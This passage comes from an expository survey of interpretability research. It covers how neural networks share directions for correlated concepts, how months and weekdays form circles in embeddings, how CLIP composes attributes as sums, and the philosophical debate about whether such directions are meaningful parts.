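When the input is a rabbit, the "pet" feature is 1 and the "cat" and "dog" features are 0. The activation vector is then the "pet" direction alone, and the readouts are the last column of the matrix: 1/3 for cat, 1/3 for dog and 2/3 for pet.

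A better decoder would not help. "Pet" is the sum of "cat" and "dog", so the rabbit produces the same activation as an input with one cat, one dog and no pets. Both inputs break the rule, and for each the autoencoder returns the nearest set of values that obeys it.

Whether this matters depends on how common rabbits are. Blending produces a total squared error of 1/3 for each lone rabbit. A network that gave cats and dogs a dimension each and always output zero for "pet" would make an error of at least 1 on every photograph that contains a cat or a dog. If one pet in a thousand is a rabbit, blending is much better, and a researcher who tests the network only on ordinary photographs will find nothing wrong with it.

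### Principal components as shared directions

This arrangement is a case of *principal component analysis*, a statistical method that finds the directions along which a data set varies most. The data points here are the lists of feature values. In the pet example, every list lies in one plane of a three-dimensional space, so two components describe the data completely. Prieto and colleagues rely on a 1989 paper in which Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik showed that the best linear autoencoder of width m projects the data onto its first m principal components. The matrix W^T W performs that projection. Each of its entries is the overlap between two feature directions, and the entry is positive when the two features vary together in the retained components.

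For real text, m components never capture everything. The interference on feature i is then

$$(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)\,f_i - \varepsilon_i$$

where the first term is the missing part of the signal and ε_i is the part of the feature that the projection loses. Summed over all features, the expected squared loss is the variance in the components that didn't fit. It is small when a few components carry most of the variance, which is roughly the case for word counts.

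Correlation alone is therefore not enough for features to share directions without losing information. Elhage and colleagues had already tried toy models with correlated pairs of features, but in their data every principal component carried significant variance. According to Prieto and colleagues, dropping some of those components collapses each correlated pair onto a single point, so the network can no longer distinguish the two features. In the pet example, the dropped component has no variance, so the network loses no information.

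### Linear and non-linear superposition

Prieto and colleagues sort features in superposition by the kind of decoder needed to recover them. They measure recovery by R², the share of a feature's variance that a decoder explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A feature is in *linear superposition* if its direction belongs to an overlapping set and some linear decoder reaches a chosen R². It is in *non-linear superposition* if only a non-linear decoder reaches that R². Cats, dogs and pets are in linear superposition, with an R² of 1. The earlier pair of sparse, independent features at opposite ends of one dimension is in non-linear superposition.

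Whether the label applies depends on both the directions and the data. If we keep the three directions from the pet example but let the three features vary independently with equal variance, the best linear decoder explains only two thirds of each feature's variance. Shi and colleagues give a general formula for the average error of a linear readout, which depends on the covariance of the features as well as their overlaps. When there are more features than dimensions, a linear readout can be perfect only if the feature values lie in a lower-dimensional space, as they do in the pet example.

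The decoder in the definition can also differ from the network's actual decoder. A network with a ReLU can hold some features in linear superposition, and Prieto and colleagues looked for such cases.

### What sharing saves

Training usually includes *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and this penalty favours sharing. The toy models usually give each of n features a direction of about unit length, so the squared lengths add up to about n. With a projection onto m principal components, they add up to exactly m. In the pet example, each of the three directions has a squared length of 2/3, for a total of 2, compared with 3 for three unit vectors. For 10,000 words in a layer 200 wide, the total is 200 with the projection and about 10,000 with unit vectors.

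The difference in weight norm between the two solutions shrinks as the layer widens and disappears when m reaches n. This is why Prieto and colleagues expect shared directions mainly in narrow layers and under weight decay. However, both solutions are idealised, and the argument depends on them reconstructing the data about equally well. If the features have little variance in common, the projection has a low weight norm because it discards most of them.

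This explanation also depends on the autoencoders' weights being *tied*, an assumption that matters more for language models. With tied weights, the network reads each feature along the same direction it uses to write it, so a useful overlap in reading forces an overlap in writing. With separate reading weights, the network could write "cat" as (1, 0), "dog" as (0, 1) and "pet" as (0, 0), and still read the number of pets perfectly by adding the two coordinates. The "pet" direction would then have length zero, and the blend would exist only in the reading weights. Weight decay on both sets of weights removes this freedom in the pet example, because the exact solution with the smallest total weight has the same W^T W as the tied network. Language models have separate reading weights and train with weight decay on a far more complicated objective, so they may end up anywhere between these two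 extremes.

### Twelve artificial months

Prieto and colleagues tested when a network with a ReLU learns the shared arrangement. They built an artificial dataset with twelve on-or-off features, one for each month. To make a sample, their program picks a month, shifts its position in the year slightly at random, and then switches each feature on or off at random, with a higher probability of on the closer its month is to that position. Neighbouring months therefore tend to occur together, while months half a year apart rarely do. They trained autoencoders of different widths on these data, some linear and some with a ReLU.

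| Width | Linear autoencoder | Autoencoder with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | Circular pattern of the principal components | The same circular pattern |
| 6 to 10 | Circular pattern of the principal components | Opposite pairs, with the ReLU removing negative interference |
| 12 | A separate perpendicular direction for each month | A separate perpendicular direction for each month |

The switch comes at six dimensions, the number needed for twelve features to form six opposite pairs at right angles to each other. With fewer dimensions, the pairs can't all be at right angles, and the circle uses the space better.

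Results were similar for data with other correlations. When the twelve features lay along a figure of eight or on a sphere, the two kinds of autoencoder gave matching results at widths of two and three but differed at a width of eight.

The correlations in the calendar data were the same at every width, so they cannot determine the outcome alone. Shi and colleagues make this point in general terms. Features that are rarely active together can point in opposite directions with little interference. Features that are often active together may need separate directions, or their overlap may help the network read them out, depending on the other statistics of the data and the network's task.

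### Words in Wikipedia passages

Artificial months have a tidy correlation structure that language lacks, so Prieto and colleagues also used the word lists behind the "Beatles" example. They made these lists from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using the 10,000 most frequent words after removing common ones such as prepositions. Each sample records which of these words occur at least once in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained the tied ReLU autoencoder from the earlier toy models on about 1.6 million samples and used 180,000 for validation. The correlations come from real text, and the researchers still know every feature because the features are the words.

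The real months show much the same pattern as the artificial ones. January appears in the same passages as February and December more often than it does with August. Principal component analysis of the data's columns for the twelve months arranges the months in a circle, in calendar order. The directions that a network of width 1,000 learned for the months form the same circle. A linear autoencoder would have to reproduce the data's principal components, but this network had a ReLU, so the match was not guaranteed.

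Prieto and colleagues then trained a linear decoder to recover which months were present. It reached an R² of 0.98, and no two month directions were perpendicular, so the months are in linear superposition by their definition. But twelve words whose directions overlapped only slightly in a layer of 1,000 dimensions would also be easy to decode linearly, and they would meet the definition too, since it requires only that the overlaps not be zero. The R² is therefore less informative than the order of the months around the circle, which connects the overlaps to the text.

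The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" align with those of the months they occur with. "December" therefore adds to the readout for "Christmas", as does "Day". If a passage mentions all twelve months, as a rainfall table might, their contributions nearly cancel, so the network doesn't falsely detect "Christmas". When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, its readout is about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81 per cent of the validation samples that contain the word, interference from the rest of the passage brings the readout closer to the correct value.

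"Beatles" is a more extreme case. The network hardly restores it without its context, and the same is true of the surnames of the band's members. Interference improves the readout for "Beatles" in 81 per cent of the samples that contain the word, the same share as for "Christmas". For "mbar", a unit of air pressure that appears beside "barometric" in articles about storms, interference helps in every sample.

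The ReLU and a negative bias largely prevent a network that relies on context from detecting the Beatles in every passage about pop music. Suppose, for illustration, that "Beatles" contributes 0.4 to its own readout, a typical context contributes another 0.4, and the bias is −0.4. The readout is then 0 for the word alone, 0 for the context alone, and 0.4 for the two together. This is well short of the target of 1, but it cuts the squared error on passages with both from 1 to 0.36. For a rare word, this gives an R² of about 0.64.

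The drawback is that the network misses the word in an unusual context, much as the pet network got the rabbit wrong. The two ways of handling interference also work together here on a single feature, since the overlaps make use of the correlation and the ReLU removes interference where the correlation is misleading.

Prieto and colleagues used their test to measure how common each kind of superposition is in a network 800 wide, with an R² threshold of 0.5. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others in non-linear superposition. If the test covered the whole vocabulary, more than half of the words met neither standard.

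The test measures which decoder a word needs, while blending concerns what the word's direction consists of, so these counts don't mean that 522 words are blended and 4,073 are packed. A very frequent word can have a direction almost to itself and still count as linear, because a small overlap with one other word satisfies the definition. A word may also need the ReLU to reach the threshold even though most of its readout comes from related words, as in the made-up example.

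### How width, weight decay and frequency change the picture

If narrow layers favour sharing, related words should lie closer together in narrow layers than in wide ones, and they did. In a network 200 wide, the word directions formed clusters for verbs, proper names, sports and other categories. The science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. At a width of 800, the clusters were much weaker without weight decay but reappeared with it. The researchers judged the clusters from two-dimensional plots, which can exaggerate such patterns, but three plotting methods gave similar results.

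Even words that the network reconstructs badly, with an R² below 0.3, fall into sensible clusters. The network represents these words along directions that related words use, but gives each word too little capacity of its own to reconstruct it well. If a rare disease appears among the medical terms, a researcher can conclude that the network has learned which words the disease goes with, but not that it can distinguish the disease from similar ones in a given passage.

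Some groups of words stop sharing directions at smaller layer widths than others. Prieto and colleagues compared the months and the first ten Roman numerals in networks of different widths. In narrow layers, both groups were arranged in order. In wider layers, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another while the numerals were still arranged in sequence. Months are more common in the text, which helps explain why they separated first. A single layer can therefore represent one group as nearly independent features and another as a shared structure.

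Longer passages had the opposite effect to wider layers. When each sample covered more text, more words were active at once, but it took fewer principal components to explain 95 per cent of the variance. A linear probe could also reproduce more of what the ReLU network recovered. The extra words carried information about one another, unlike the features in the independent toy model, where having more of them active makes recovery harder.

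These trends agree with the argument from weight decay, but no theory yet predicts the width at which a word will stop sharing directions. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave untied autoencoders and more realistic representations for future work.

The main results also held on a second collection, OpenWebText, and in a small transformer. The transformer had two layers and a width of 768, and was trained to output, at every position in a text, which words had appeared so far. It too developed clusters of related words and a circle of months. This shows that the pattern doesn't depend on the simple encoder, but the task is still a form of remembering lists of words, whereas a language model has to predict the next word.

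### The same circle from word counts alone

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, also arrived at the circle of months, but by studying word embeddings, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it. For every pair of words, they computed how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. Such embeddings reproduce the strongest patterns in the resulting table.

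For the months, the number depends almost only on how far apart two months are, so January and February score about the same as November and December. Each row of the table is therefore a shifted copy of the row above, and the basic patterns of any such table are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves completes one cycle per year, so a month's first two coordinates are the cosine and sine of its position in the year, which puts the twelve months on a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples in further dimensions, and one such ripple is visible in a three-dimensional plot of the bag-of-words months. Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted shapes also matched the internal representations of language models.

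The researchers then removed the scores between all pairs of months, kept the scores between months and other words, and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, while "beach" does the reverse. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which are not seasonal, did not restore it.

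This result supports the idea that a concept's direction reflects its relations to many others. If only direct co-occurrence mattered, the months would have lost their order. The result also shows that networks can share directions even when they have plenty of dimensions, although the bag-of-words experiments might suggest otherwise. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the circle appears even when the embedding has as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. The two findings are compatible because the networks are trained for different tasks. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct each word separately, so with enough dimensions it works best when the words don't share directions. An embedding is trained to make the overlaps between vectors match the co-occurrence of the words, so it still needs those overlaps when it has extra dimensions.

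How concepts blend in a language model depends on whether it is more like the autoencoder or the embedding. If it is like the autoencoder, blends should occur mostly among rare concepts that the layer has no room for. If it is like the embedding, related concepts will overlap however wide the layer is. Training on next-word prediction may encourage this overlap, since words that call for similar continuations can share the weights that produce them.

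Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other symmetries and tested the months again on a separate text, a 17-million-word Wikipedia extract. The distance between two months predicted 87 per cent of the variance in their co-occurrence scores. The predicted positions of the months matched the actual embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels. The match was similarly close, at 0.98, for the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. The chord embeddings lie on two interleaved circles. Since chords have no dictionary meaning, this result illustrates that statistics alone can produce an orderly arrangement.

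### Circles and maps with another cause

An orderly arrangement can also appear when nothing in the data is correlated. The network that adds numbers as on a clock face forms circles even though every pair of numbers occurs only once in the data, so no number appears with one number more often than with another. Storan and colleagues likewise distinguish their subject, symmetry in the statistics of a text, from networks whose task is to learn such an operation.

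Prieto and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing two kinds of features. A *presence-coding* feature records whether something is there, such as the word "January". These features form a meaningful arrangement in the layer only if correlations and a lack of room cause it. A *value-coding* feature records a number, such as an angle or a longitude, along one direction. If one direction encodes longitude and another latitude, plotting the two against each other produces a map of the cities, even if the features do not overlap at all.

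They demonstrated this with the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. Given two cities, the network had to identify which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. The easiest way to do this is to store each city's coordinates and subtract them. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate directions reduced the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing only those directions reduced it to 22 per cent. The network relied on this map for its task, and co-occurrence played no part in forming it.

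In this network, the vector for Denver is roughly a weighted sum of an east–west direction and a north–south direction. The network uses longitude and latitude in its computations, and Denver and Boulder share a direction because they are close together on the map, not because they appear in the same passages. A careless test for blending would still count Denver as a blend, because the combination is short and its weights are predictable.

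Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two causes apart by checking whether the arrangement follows the pattern of co-activation. This works well when researchers design the data, but in text the two patterns often coincide because people mention nearby places together. Karkada and colleagues modelled the co-occurrence of the 48 contiguous American states as a function of distance alone, and the main patterns their model predicts agree well with those in word embeddings and language models. They also proved that, under their assumptions, a linear probe can read coordinates from representations that arose purely from co-occurrence statistics. Finding latitude and longitude in a language model with a probe therefore does not establish that the model has value-coding features like those in the compass network.

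The causes may also act one after the other. Text statistics could arrange the months in a circle, which the model could then use to work out which month comes five months after November. If removing the circle's directions made the model fail at such sums, that would show that the model uses them, as the same kind of test did for the cities. Finding out how the circle formed would instead require changing the training text, and the deleted month scores suggest that much of it would have to be removed.

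## Composite concepts as sums of simpler directions

A network that already has directions for "small", "white" and "bird" can represent a small white bird by adding them, whether or not the layer has free dimensions. This is composition, which Olah distinguishes from superposition. It also differs from sharing caused by co-occurrence, because "small" and "white" can both help describe a bird even if they appear together no more often than chance predicts. For the sum to represent the whole accurately, it must match the vector that the network computes for small white birds, and in real models the match is only partial.

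### From word arithmetic to ideal words

The idea that meanings can be added together became famous in 2013 through word2vec, a network with one hidden layer, often about 300 neurons wide, that learns a vector for each word by predicting a missing word from the words around it. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lies close to the vector for "queen", so the step from "man" to "king" is nearly the same vector as the step from "woman" to "queen". The same kind of sum works for "boy" and "girl" and for "uncle" and "aunt". Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, takes this as a sign that the space contains a direction for gender.

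Word2vec gives a word the same vector in every sentence. A transformer computes a vector for a whole phrase, and each word can change what the others contribute, so the phrase's vector need not be a sum of fixed word vectors. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) examines how close phrase vectors come to such sums in CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text. CLIP is trained to bring a picture's vector close to its caption's, so a picture can be classified by finding which of several captions has the closest vector.

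Take all captions that combine a colour from one list with an object from another. The approximation is

$$u_{\text{green house}} \approx u_0 + u_{\text{green}} + u_{\text{house}}$$

Here u_0 is the average vector of all the captions, and u_green is the average vector of the captions that contain "green", minus u_0. The object vectors are computed the same way. Trager and colleagues call these colour and object vectors *ideal words* and prove that, if every caption counts equally, no other sum of this form approximates the caption vectors with a smaller total squared error. An ideal word differs from the vector that CLIP computes for the word alone. The ideal words for the colours add up to zero, so u_green describes green only relative to the other colours on the list.

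One can compute these averages for any set of vectors, even random ones, so it matters how closely the sums match the original vectors. With two colours and two objects, the match is exact if the step from "red bike" to "red house" is the same vector as the step from "green bike" to "green house". If the two steps differ, the best sum misses each of the four caption vectors by a quarter of the difference. Exact sums also occupy relatively few dimensions. MIT-States, one of the datasets in the study, has 115 attributes and 245 objects. If the vectors for all 28,175 pairs were exact sums, they would fit into 359 dimensions.

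Trager and colleagues tested the approximation by classifying images with the 360 ideal words in place of the 28,175 captions. The share of images for which CLIP identified both the right attribute and the right object rose from 7.7 to 11.5 per cent. On a dataset of shoes, it fell from 12.4 to 10.8 per cent. On both datasets, ideal words did better than the vectors of single-word captions such as "image of a house". Averaging can also remove an unwanted property from a caption's vector. When CLIP classifies hair colour, it is less accurate for some combinations of hair colour and gender. Averaging the vectors for the male and female versions of each caption raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 72.8 to 83.9 per cent, but lowered average accuracy by about two percentage points.

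Sums work because of how CLIP scores a match. It exponentiates the dot product of a caption's vector and an image's vector to get a probability, so adding vectors multiplies probabilities. Trager and colleagues prove that the captions are exact sums if and only if the parts are independent in the model's probabilities for every image. For a given picture, knowing that the object is a house must not change the probability of "green". This condition is strict, but classification needs only a weaker one. If the best colour for a picture is the same whichever object the caption names, and the best object is the same whichever colour it names, the sums select the same caption as the original vectors.

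"Green house" can also mean a greenhouse, a meaning that the sum of "green" and "house" leaves out. Trager and colleagues fed text encodings into an image generator and found that in "a photo of a green house" the word "house" alters the meaning of "green". When they instead built the encoding from ideal words, which are averages computed from five colours and four objects, "green" simply meant the colour. The averaging had removed whatever was specific to that pair of words. If a network treats a combination as a concept of its own, one would look for that concept in what the averaging removed.

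### Right angles between attributes

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, call a group of alternative concepts, such as colours or shapes, an *attribute*. They took pictures of single objects in three colours and three shapes, averaged CLIP's vectors for each colour and each shape, and subtracted the overall mean. The resulting colour directions were roughly perpendicular to the shape directions, but directions within an attribute, such as "red" and "blue", were not perpendicular to each other. They saw the same pattern in bird photographs that varied in colour and size, and in a language model's activations for true and false statements on three topics.

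This pattern is weaker evidence for composition than it looks. If each colour has equally many pictures, the three colour averages sum to zero after the overall mean is subtracted, and if they are also equally long, they must be 120 degrees apart. The right angles between colours and shapes can also arise without any learned structure. Stein and colleagues prove that these angles are expected in a wide layer if the vector for each combination, such as "red cube", is drawn at random from a normal distribution. With three colours and three shapes, adding a colour vector and a shape vector would explain only about half of the variance among such random vectors.

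They also tested more directly whether component concepts predict a composite one. For example, they scored each picture by its cosine similarity to "red" and to "sphere", then trained a linear model to tell from those scores whether the picture showed a red sphere. Using the averages from labelled examples, prediction was perfect for the coloured shapes but only moderately good for the statements. The mean average precision was 1.000 for the shapes, 0.808 for the birds and 0.625 for the statements, compared with 0.568, 0.445 and 0.461 for random directions.

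Researchers usually have no labels and must find the directions from the activations alone. A direction found this way can detect its own concept correctly but give a poor detector for a composite concept when added to another direction. Suppose a red cube has the vector (1, 1), a red sphere (1, −1), a blue cube (−1, 1) and a blue sphere (−1, −1). The direction (1, −0.9) detects "red" correctly, since it gives both red objects a positive score and both blue ones a negative score. The direction (0.8, 1) detects "cube" correctly in the same way. Their sum, (1.8, 0.1), gives the red cube a score of 1.9 and the red sphere 1.7, so it hardly distinguishes the two. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) also detect "red" and "cube", but their sum, (1, 1), gives the red cube a score of 2 and the red sphere 0.

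Earlier methods allow this kind of error. Principal component analysis makes all directions perpendicular, including "red" and "blue", while clustering methods don't require any right angles. Stein and colleagues designed *compositional concept extraction*, or CCE, to make concepts from different attributes perpendicular but allow any angle between concepts of the same attribute. The method looks for a small subspace in which the activations form tight, well-separated clusters. It alternates between clustering the activations inside the current subspace and adjusting the subspace to sharpen the clusters. The cluster centres become the concepts of one attribute, such as the colours. CCE then removes that subspace from every activation and searches what remains for the next attribute, so the new directions must be perpendicular to the old ones.

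On the coloured shapes, the directions CCE found had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the averages from labels, compared with at most 0.75 for earlier methods. The figures were 0.77 and 0.72 for birds, and 0.80 and 0.69 for statements. The table shows how well the directions add up.

| Test | Data | Averages from labels | CCE | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a combination from its parts (higher is better) | Coloured shapes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
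| | Birds | 0.808 | 0.648 | 0.663 |
| | Statements | 0.625 | 0.545 | 0.551 |
| Error when rebuilding an activation from its concepts (lower is better) | Coloured shapes | 3.162 | 3.163 | 3.367 |
| | Birds | 0.462 | 0.459 | 0.472 |
| | Statements | 3.743 | 3.689 | 3.708 |

CCE was the best unsupervised method at reconstructing activations, but it predicted combinations better than earlier methods only on the coloured shapes. Requiring right angles is evidently not enough for realistic data. CCE did find usable concepts that the bird dataset has no labels for, such as "birds in hands". Adding "white birds" to that concept produced a direction whose top pictures showed white birds in somebody's hand. Stein and colleagues also note that some phrases are not sums, since "hot" plus "dog" does not give a hot dog.

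### What unseen combinations demand

A training set may contain many pictures of a cat on a person and hardly any of a person on a cat, but the caption "a photo of a person" should fit both. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) worked out what embeddings this requires. Their theorem concerns k yes-or-no concepts that can occur in all 2^k combinations. The encoder is fixed, and one linear classifier per concept is applied to its output. Gradient descent on the logistic loss trains the classifiers on only some of the combinations and leads each one to the boundary with the widest margin between its two classes.

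Uselis and colleagues impose three conditions. The classifiers must have a region of the space for every combination of concepts (*divisibility*), classify every combination correctly after training on any permitted subset (*transferability*), and give the same probabilities whichever permitted subset they were trained on (*stability*). For k concepts, a permitted subset is either any set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations or one combination plus the k others that differ from it in a single concept. With six concepts, this means 33 or 7 of the 64 combinations.

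Under these conditions, the embedding of a combination c is a sum with one part per concept,

$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}$$

and the difference between a concept's "yes" part and its "no" part is perpendicular to the same difference for every other concept. The converse holds as well, so embeddings with this structure generalise in the required sense.

The earlier example, with "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), shows why overlap causes trouble. A text with neither concept has the vector (0, 0), and a text about a happy cat has (1.6, 0.8), the exact sum of the two directions. Suppose we train the "cat" classifier on a text with neither concept, one with only a cat and one that is only happy. The widest margin comes from weights proportional to (1, −0.75), which cancel happiness, so the classifier also detects the cat in the happy-cat text.

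Now suppose we replace the text that is only happy with the happy-cat text. The classifier with the widest margin then has weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.5, halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 0). A happy text without a cat scores 0.6, so the classifier wrongly labels it as a cat text. If "happy" pointed along (0, 1), both training sets would produce the same, correct classifier.

With an overlap of 0.3 instead of 0.6, the classifier would be right about all four texts after either training set, but its probabilities would depend on which set we used. Exact right angles therefore follow more from requiring stability than from requiring accuracy. Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealisation that may hold only approximately in practice. They also point out that the theorem assumes the classifiers are retrained on different subsets while the encoder stays fixed, whereas developers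 train a real encoder once, on one dataset.

Real models satisfy the theorem's conclusion only in part. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, the related SigLIP models, and DINO, a family of vision models trained without captions, on sets of images that vary systematically in properties such as shape, size, position and colour. They kept only the part of the embeddings that classifiers for these properties use, and rescaled it so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the score. Sums of parts explained 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, against 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. The directions along which different concepts change had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, against 0.32 in an untrained network, so training brings them closer to right angles.

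Models whose embeddings were closer to sums also did better on unseen combinations. The researchers trained classifiers on a tenth of all combinations and tested them on another tenth. The correlation held across datasets and amounts of training data, but the models differed in many other ways, and one of those differences could explain both properties.

The theorem conflicts with what happens in a full layer, which has no directions left at right angles to those already in use. Uselis and colleagues also prove that, even without right angles, linear classifiers need at least k dimensions to classify every combination of k concepts correctly, however many values each concept has. As the number of concepts approaches the layer's width, the values of each concept have to lie nearly on a line.

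Toy models with sparse features can represent more features than dimensions only because the combinations they get wrong almost never occur. They may therefore also misrepresent a new combination that matters. Blended concepts depart from right angles for a different reason. If "zebra" combines "horse" and "striped", its direction overlaps with both by design. This doesn't contradict the theorem about right angles, which applies to concepts that vary freely, because nearly every photograph of a zebra shows a striped animal shaped like a horse.

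### Errors that follow from overlap

If overlaps make combinations unreliable, the angles between the parts should show in advance which combinations a model will get wrong. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested this prediction on language models. They assign a combination C a score for *compositional interference*, computed from the directions a_i of the features that matter for it:

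$$CI(C) = \max_i \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j\neq i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

S is the set of these features. For two directions, the score is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when they are at right angles and 0.5 when they lie on the same line. Computing the score doesn't require running the model on the combination itself.

Lu and colleagues first trained small transformers on SCAN, an artificial task in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They showed each model between 4 and 80 per cent of the possible commands. Accuracy was lowest on the commands with the most interference, except in models that got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. The effect remained when they controlled for command length and for how often words appeared together.

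They then gave three language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions for which the model could answer each step separately, and used the activations for the separate steps as the directions. When they grouped questions by interference, average accuracy in the 3-billion-parameter model had a correlation of −0.855 with interference. In another experiment, the overlap between the activation for a fact in English and a subspace for a second language helped predict whether the model would recall the fact in that language. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5, which they suggest may store facts directly in Chinese because of its bilingual training.

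These results support the idea that overlap leads to errors, but they don't prove it. Raw angles mostly reflected the type of prompt, so Lu and colleagues had to subtract the average of each cluster of prompts. They also chose the layer using a validation set, and they did not test whether changing an angle changed the errors. Two questions with similar activations might also be hard to chain for another reason, such as the model confusing them.

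In the earlier autoencoders, by contrast, overlap helped with words that often occur together. The score uses absolute cosines, so it counts overlap that helps the readout the same as overlap that harms it.

### Which colour belongs to which shape

Even with perfectly perpendicular directions, a sum doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape. If CLIP's caption vectors were pure sums, "a red circle beside a blue square" and "a red square beside a blue circle" would have identical vectors, and every picture would match both captions equally well. Researchers call the task of linking each attribute to the right object the *binding problem*.

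Earlier studies suggested that CLIP treats images and captions as unordered collections of concepts. To test this, researchers swap the attributes in a correct caption and check whether the model scores the original higher. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) claims that CLIP behaves this way when comparing images with captions, but not within images alone or text alone. If that is right, the embeddings contain more than the sum of their concepts, and the failure to bind attributes to objects occurs when the model matches images with captions.

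A sum can preserve binding if the network has separate directions for "red on the left" and "red on the right". Lu and colleagues recount that Paul Smolensky proposed orthogonal representations in 1990 as a way to attach values to roles. This uses up dimensions quickly. Four colours and four shapes need eight directions, or sixteen if there are two positions, and the network must learn "red" separately for each position. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that a flat sum also loses the grouping within a phrase, so it doesn't distinguish a "(small blue) car" from a "small (blue car)".

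### When one direction is not enough

The values of an attribute can also form a structure, as weekdays form a circle. A single direction suits a concept that is present to some degree, because the length along it can represent the degree. Being Tuesday is not a matter of degree, so the position on the circle identifies the day.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define when a feature needs several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent, such as a place's latitude and longitude, or never active together, such as different dog breeds. A circle of weekdays is irreducible, because each coordinate carries information about the other and both are needed to represent most days.

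This changes the picture of an activation only slightly. It is still a sum, but each term is now a point in a small subspace:

$$h = \sum_i V_i f_i$$

Here f_i is a short list of numbers, and the matrix V_i places it in the layer. The subspaces of different features are nearly perpendicular. Engels and colleagues found circles for days and months in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B provided evidence that the models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Engels and colleagues also found that adding an early or late time of day to a weekday moved it slightly towards the previous or next day, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously.

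*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) argues against that last step. The researchers moved Llama 3.1's activations around the weekday circle at constant speed in an early layer and measured how later layers responded. The response was small near each weekday and large between neighbouring days, so the model's behaviour changed in seven steps. Nearly 33,000 excerpts from web pages also fell into seven clusters, with few between them.

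The model represented the time of day separately from the weekday. In prompts such as "It was 9 am on Tuesday", 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. Changing the hour shifted activations within that plane by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused similarly small shifts. Moving activations along the weekday circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, while moving them along the separate time direction changed it by one to two hours.

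"Tuesday morning" is therefore close to a sum of a weekday and a time of day on nearly perpendicular axes, much as "red cube" is a sum of a colour and a shape. Changing the surrounding text also shifted all seven days together without rotating them, as expected if context and weekday add up. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday combines only two related directions, but it does not seem to represent any concept in the model.

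Other attributes may be more continuous than weekdays. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) developed a probe that requires no assumption about how a quantity such as a year appears in the activations. It learns which functions of the year a linear readout can recover, then finds the directions along which the model writes them. Modell applied it to Llama 2's activations for the names of almost 30,000 songs, films and books. The release dates formed a curve through several dimensions, along which the decades were roughly linearly separable. Adding vectors that follow this curve changed the release year the model gave for a work, so the model uses the curve. Modell did not run Gupta and colleagues' tests for gaps between the values in these experiments.

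### What remains of red without colour

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected to the idea that meanings have parts. If the meaning of "red" consists of "colour" and something else, taking away "colour" should leave another meaning behind. But whatever distinguishes red from other colours already implies that the thing has a colour. So either the remainder already means "red" and "colour" was never needed, or the remainder isn't a meaning at all. Fodor called this the *residuum problem*. Grindrod applies it to language models and adds a related problem about degrees. If "royal" is one part of "king", it is unclear what a king with half of that part would be.

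Grindrod doesn't endorse a reply to Fodor's objection, but ideal words suggest one. If the average over all colours stands for "colour", subtracting it from the average for "red" leaves a vector that describes how red differs from the typical colour. Trager and colleagues claim only a relative meaning for this vector, which is not a meaning in its own right. Adding it to the vector for a house of average colour still gives approximately the vector for a red house. The objection therefore counts against treating every term of a sum as a concept, but not against the claim that a composite concept's vector is a sum. The version of the objection about degrees has a similar answer, since a point between two vectors need not stand for anything, as with the points between Monday and Tuesday.

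Grindrod's own view is a form of *holism*, in which words in a language model get their meaning from their relations to other words and not from a stock of basic parts. Features are then no more basic than words, and their meaning also depends on what lies near them. Grindrod imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Some strips would fit several words, and one could rebuild the words from the strips, but the strips would have no meaning. In the same way, rebuilding an activation from a few directions doesn't show that those directions are more basic than the concept they add up to. In the layer with cats, dogs and pets, it is likewise unclear whether some directions are more basic than others.

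## How a network acquires a new concept during training

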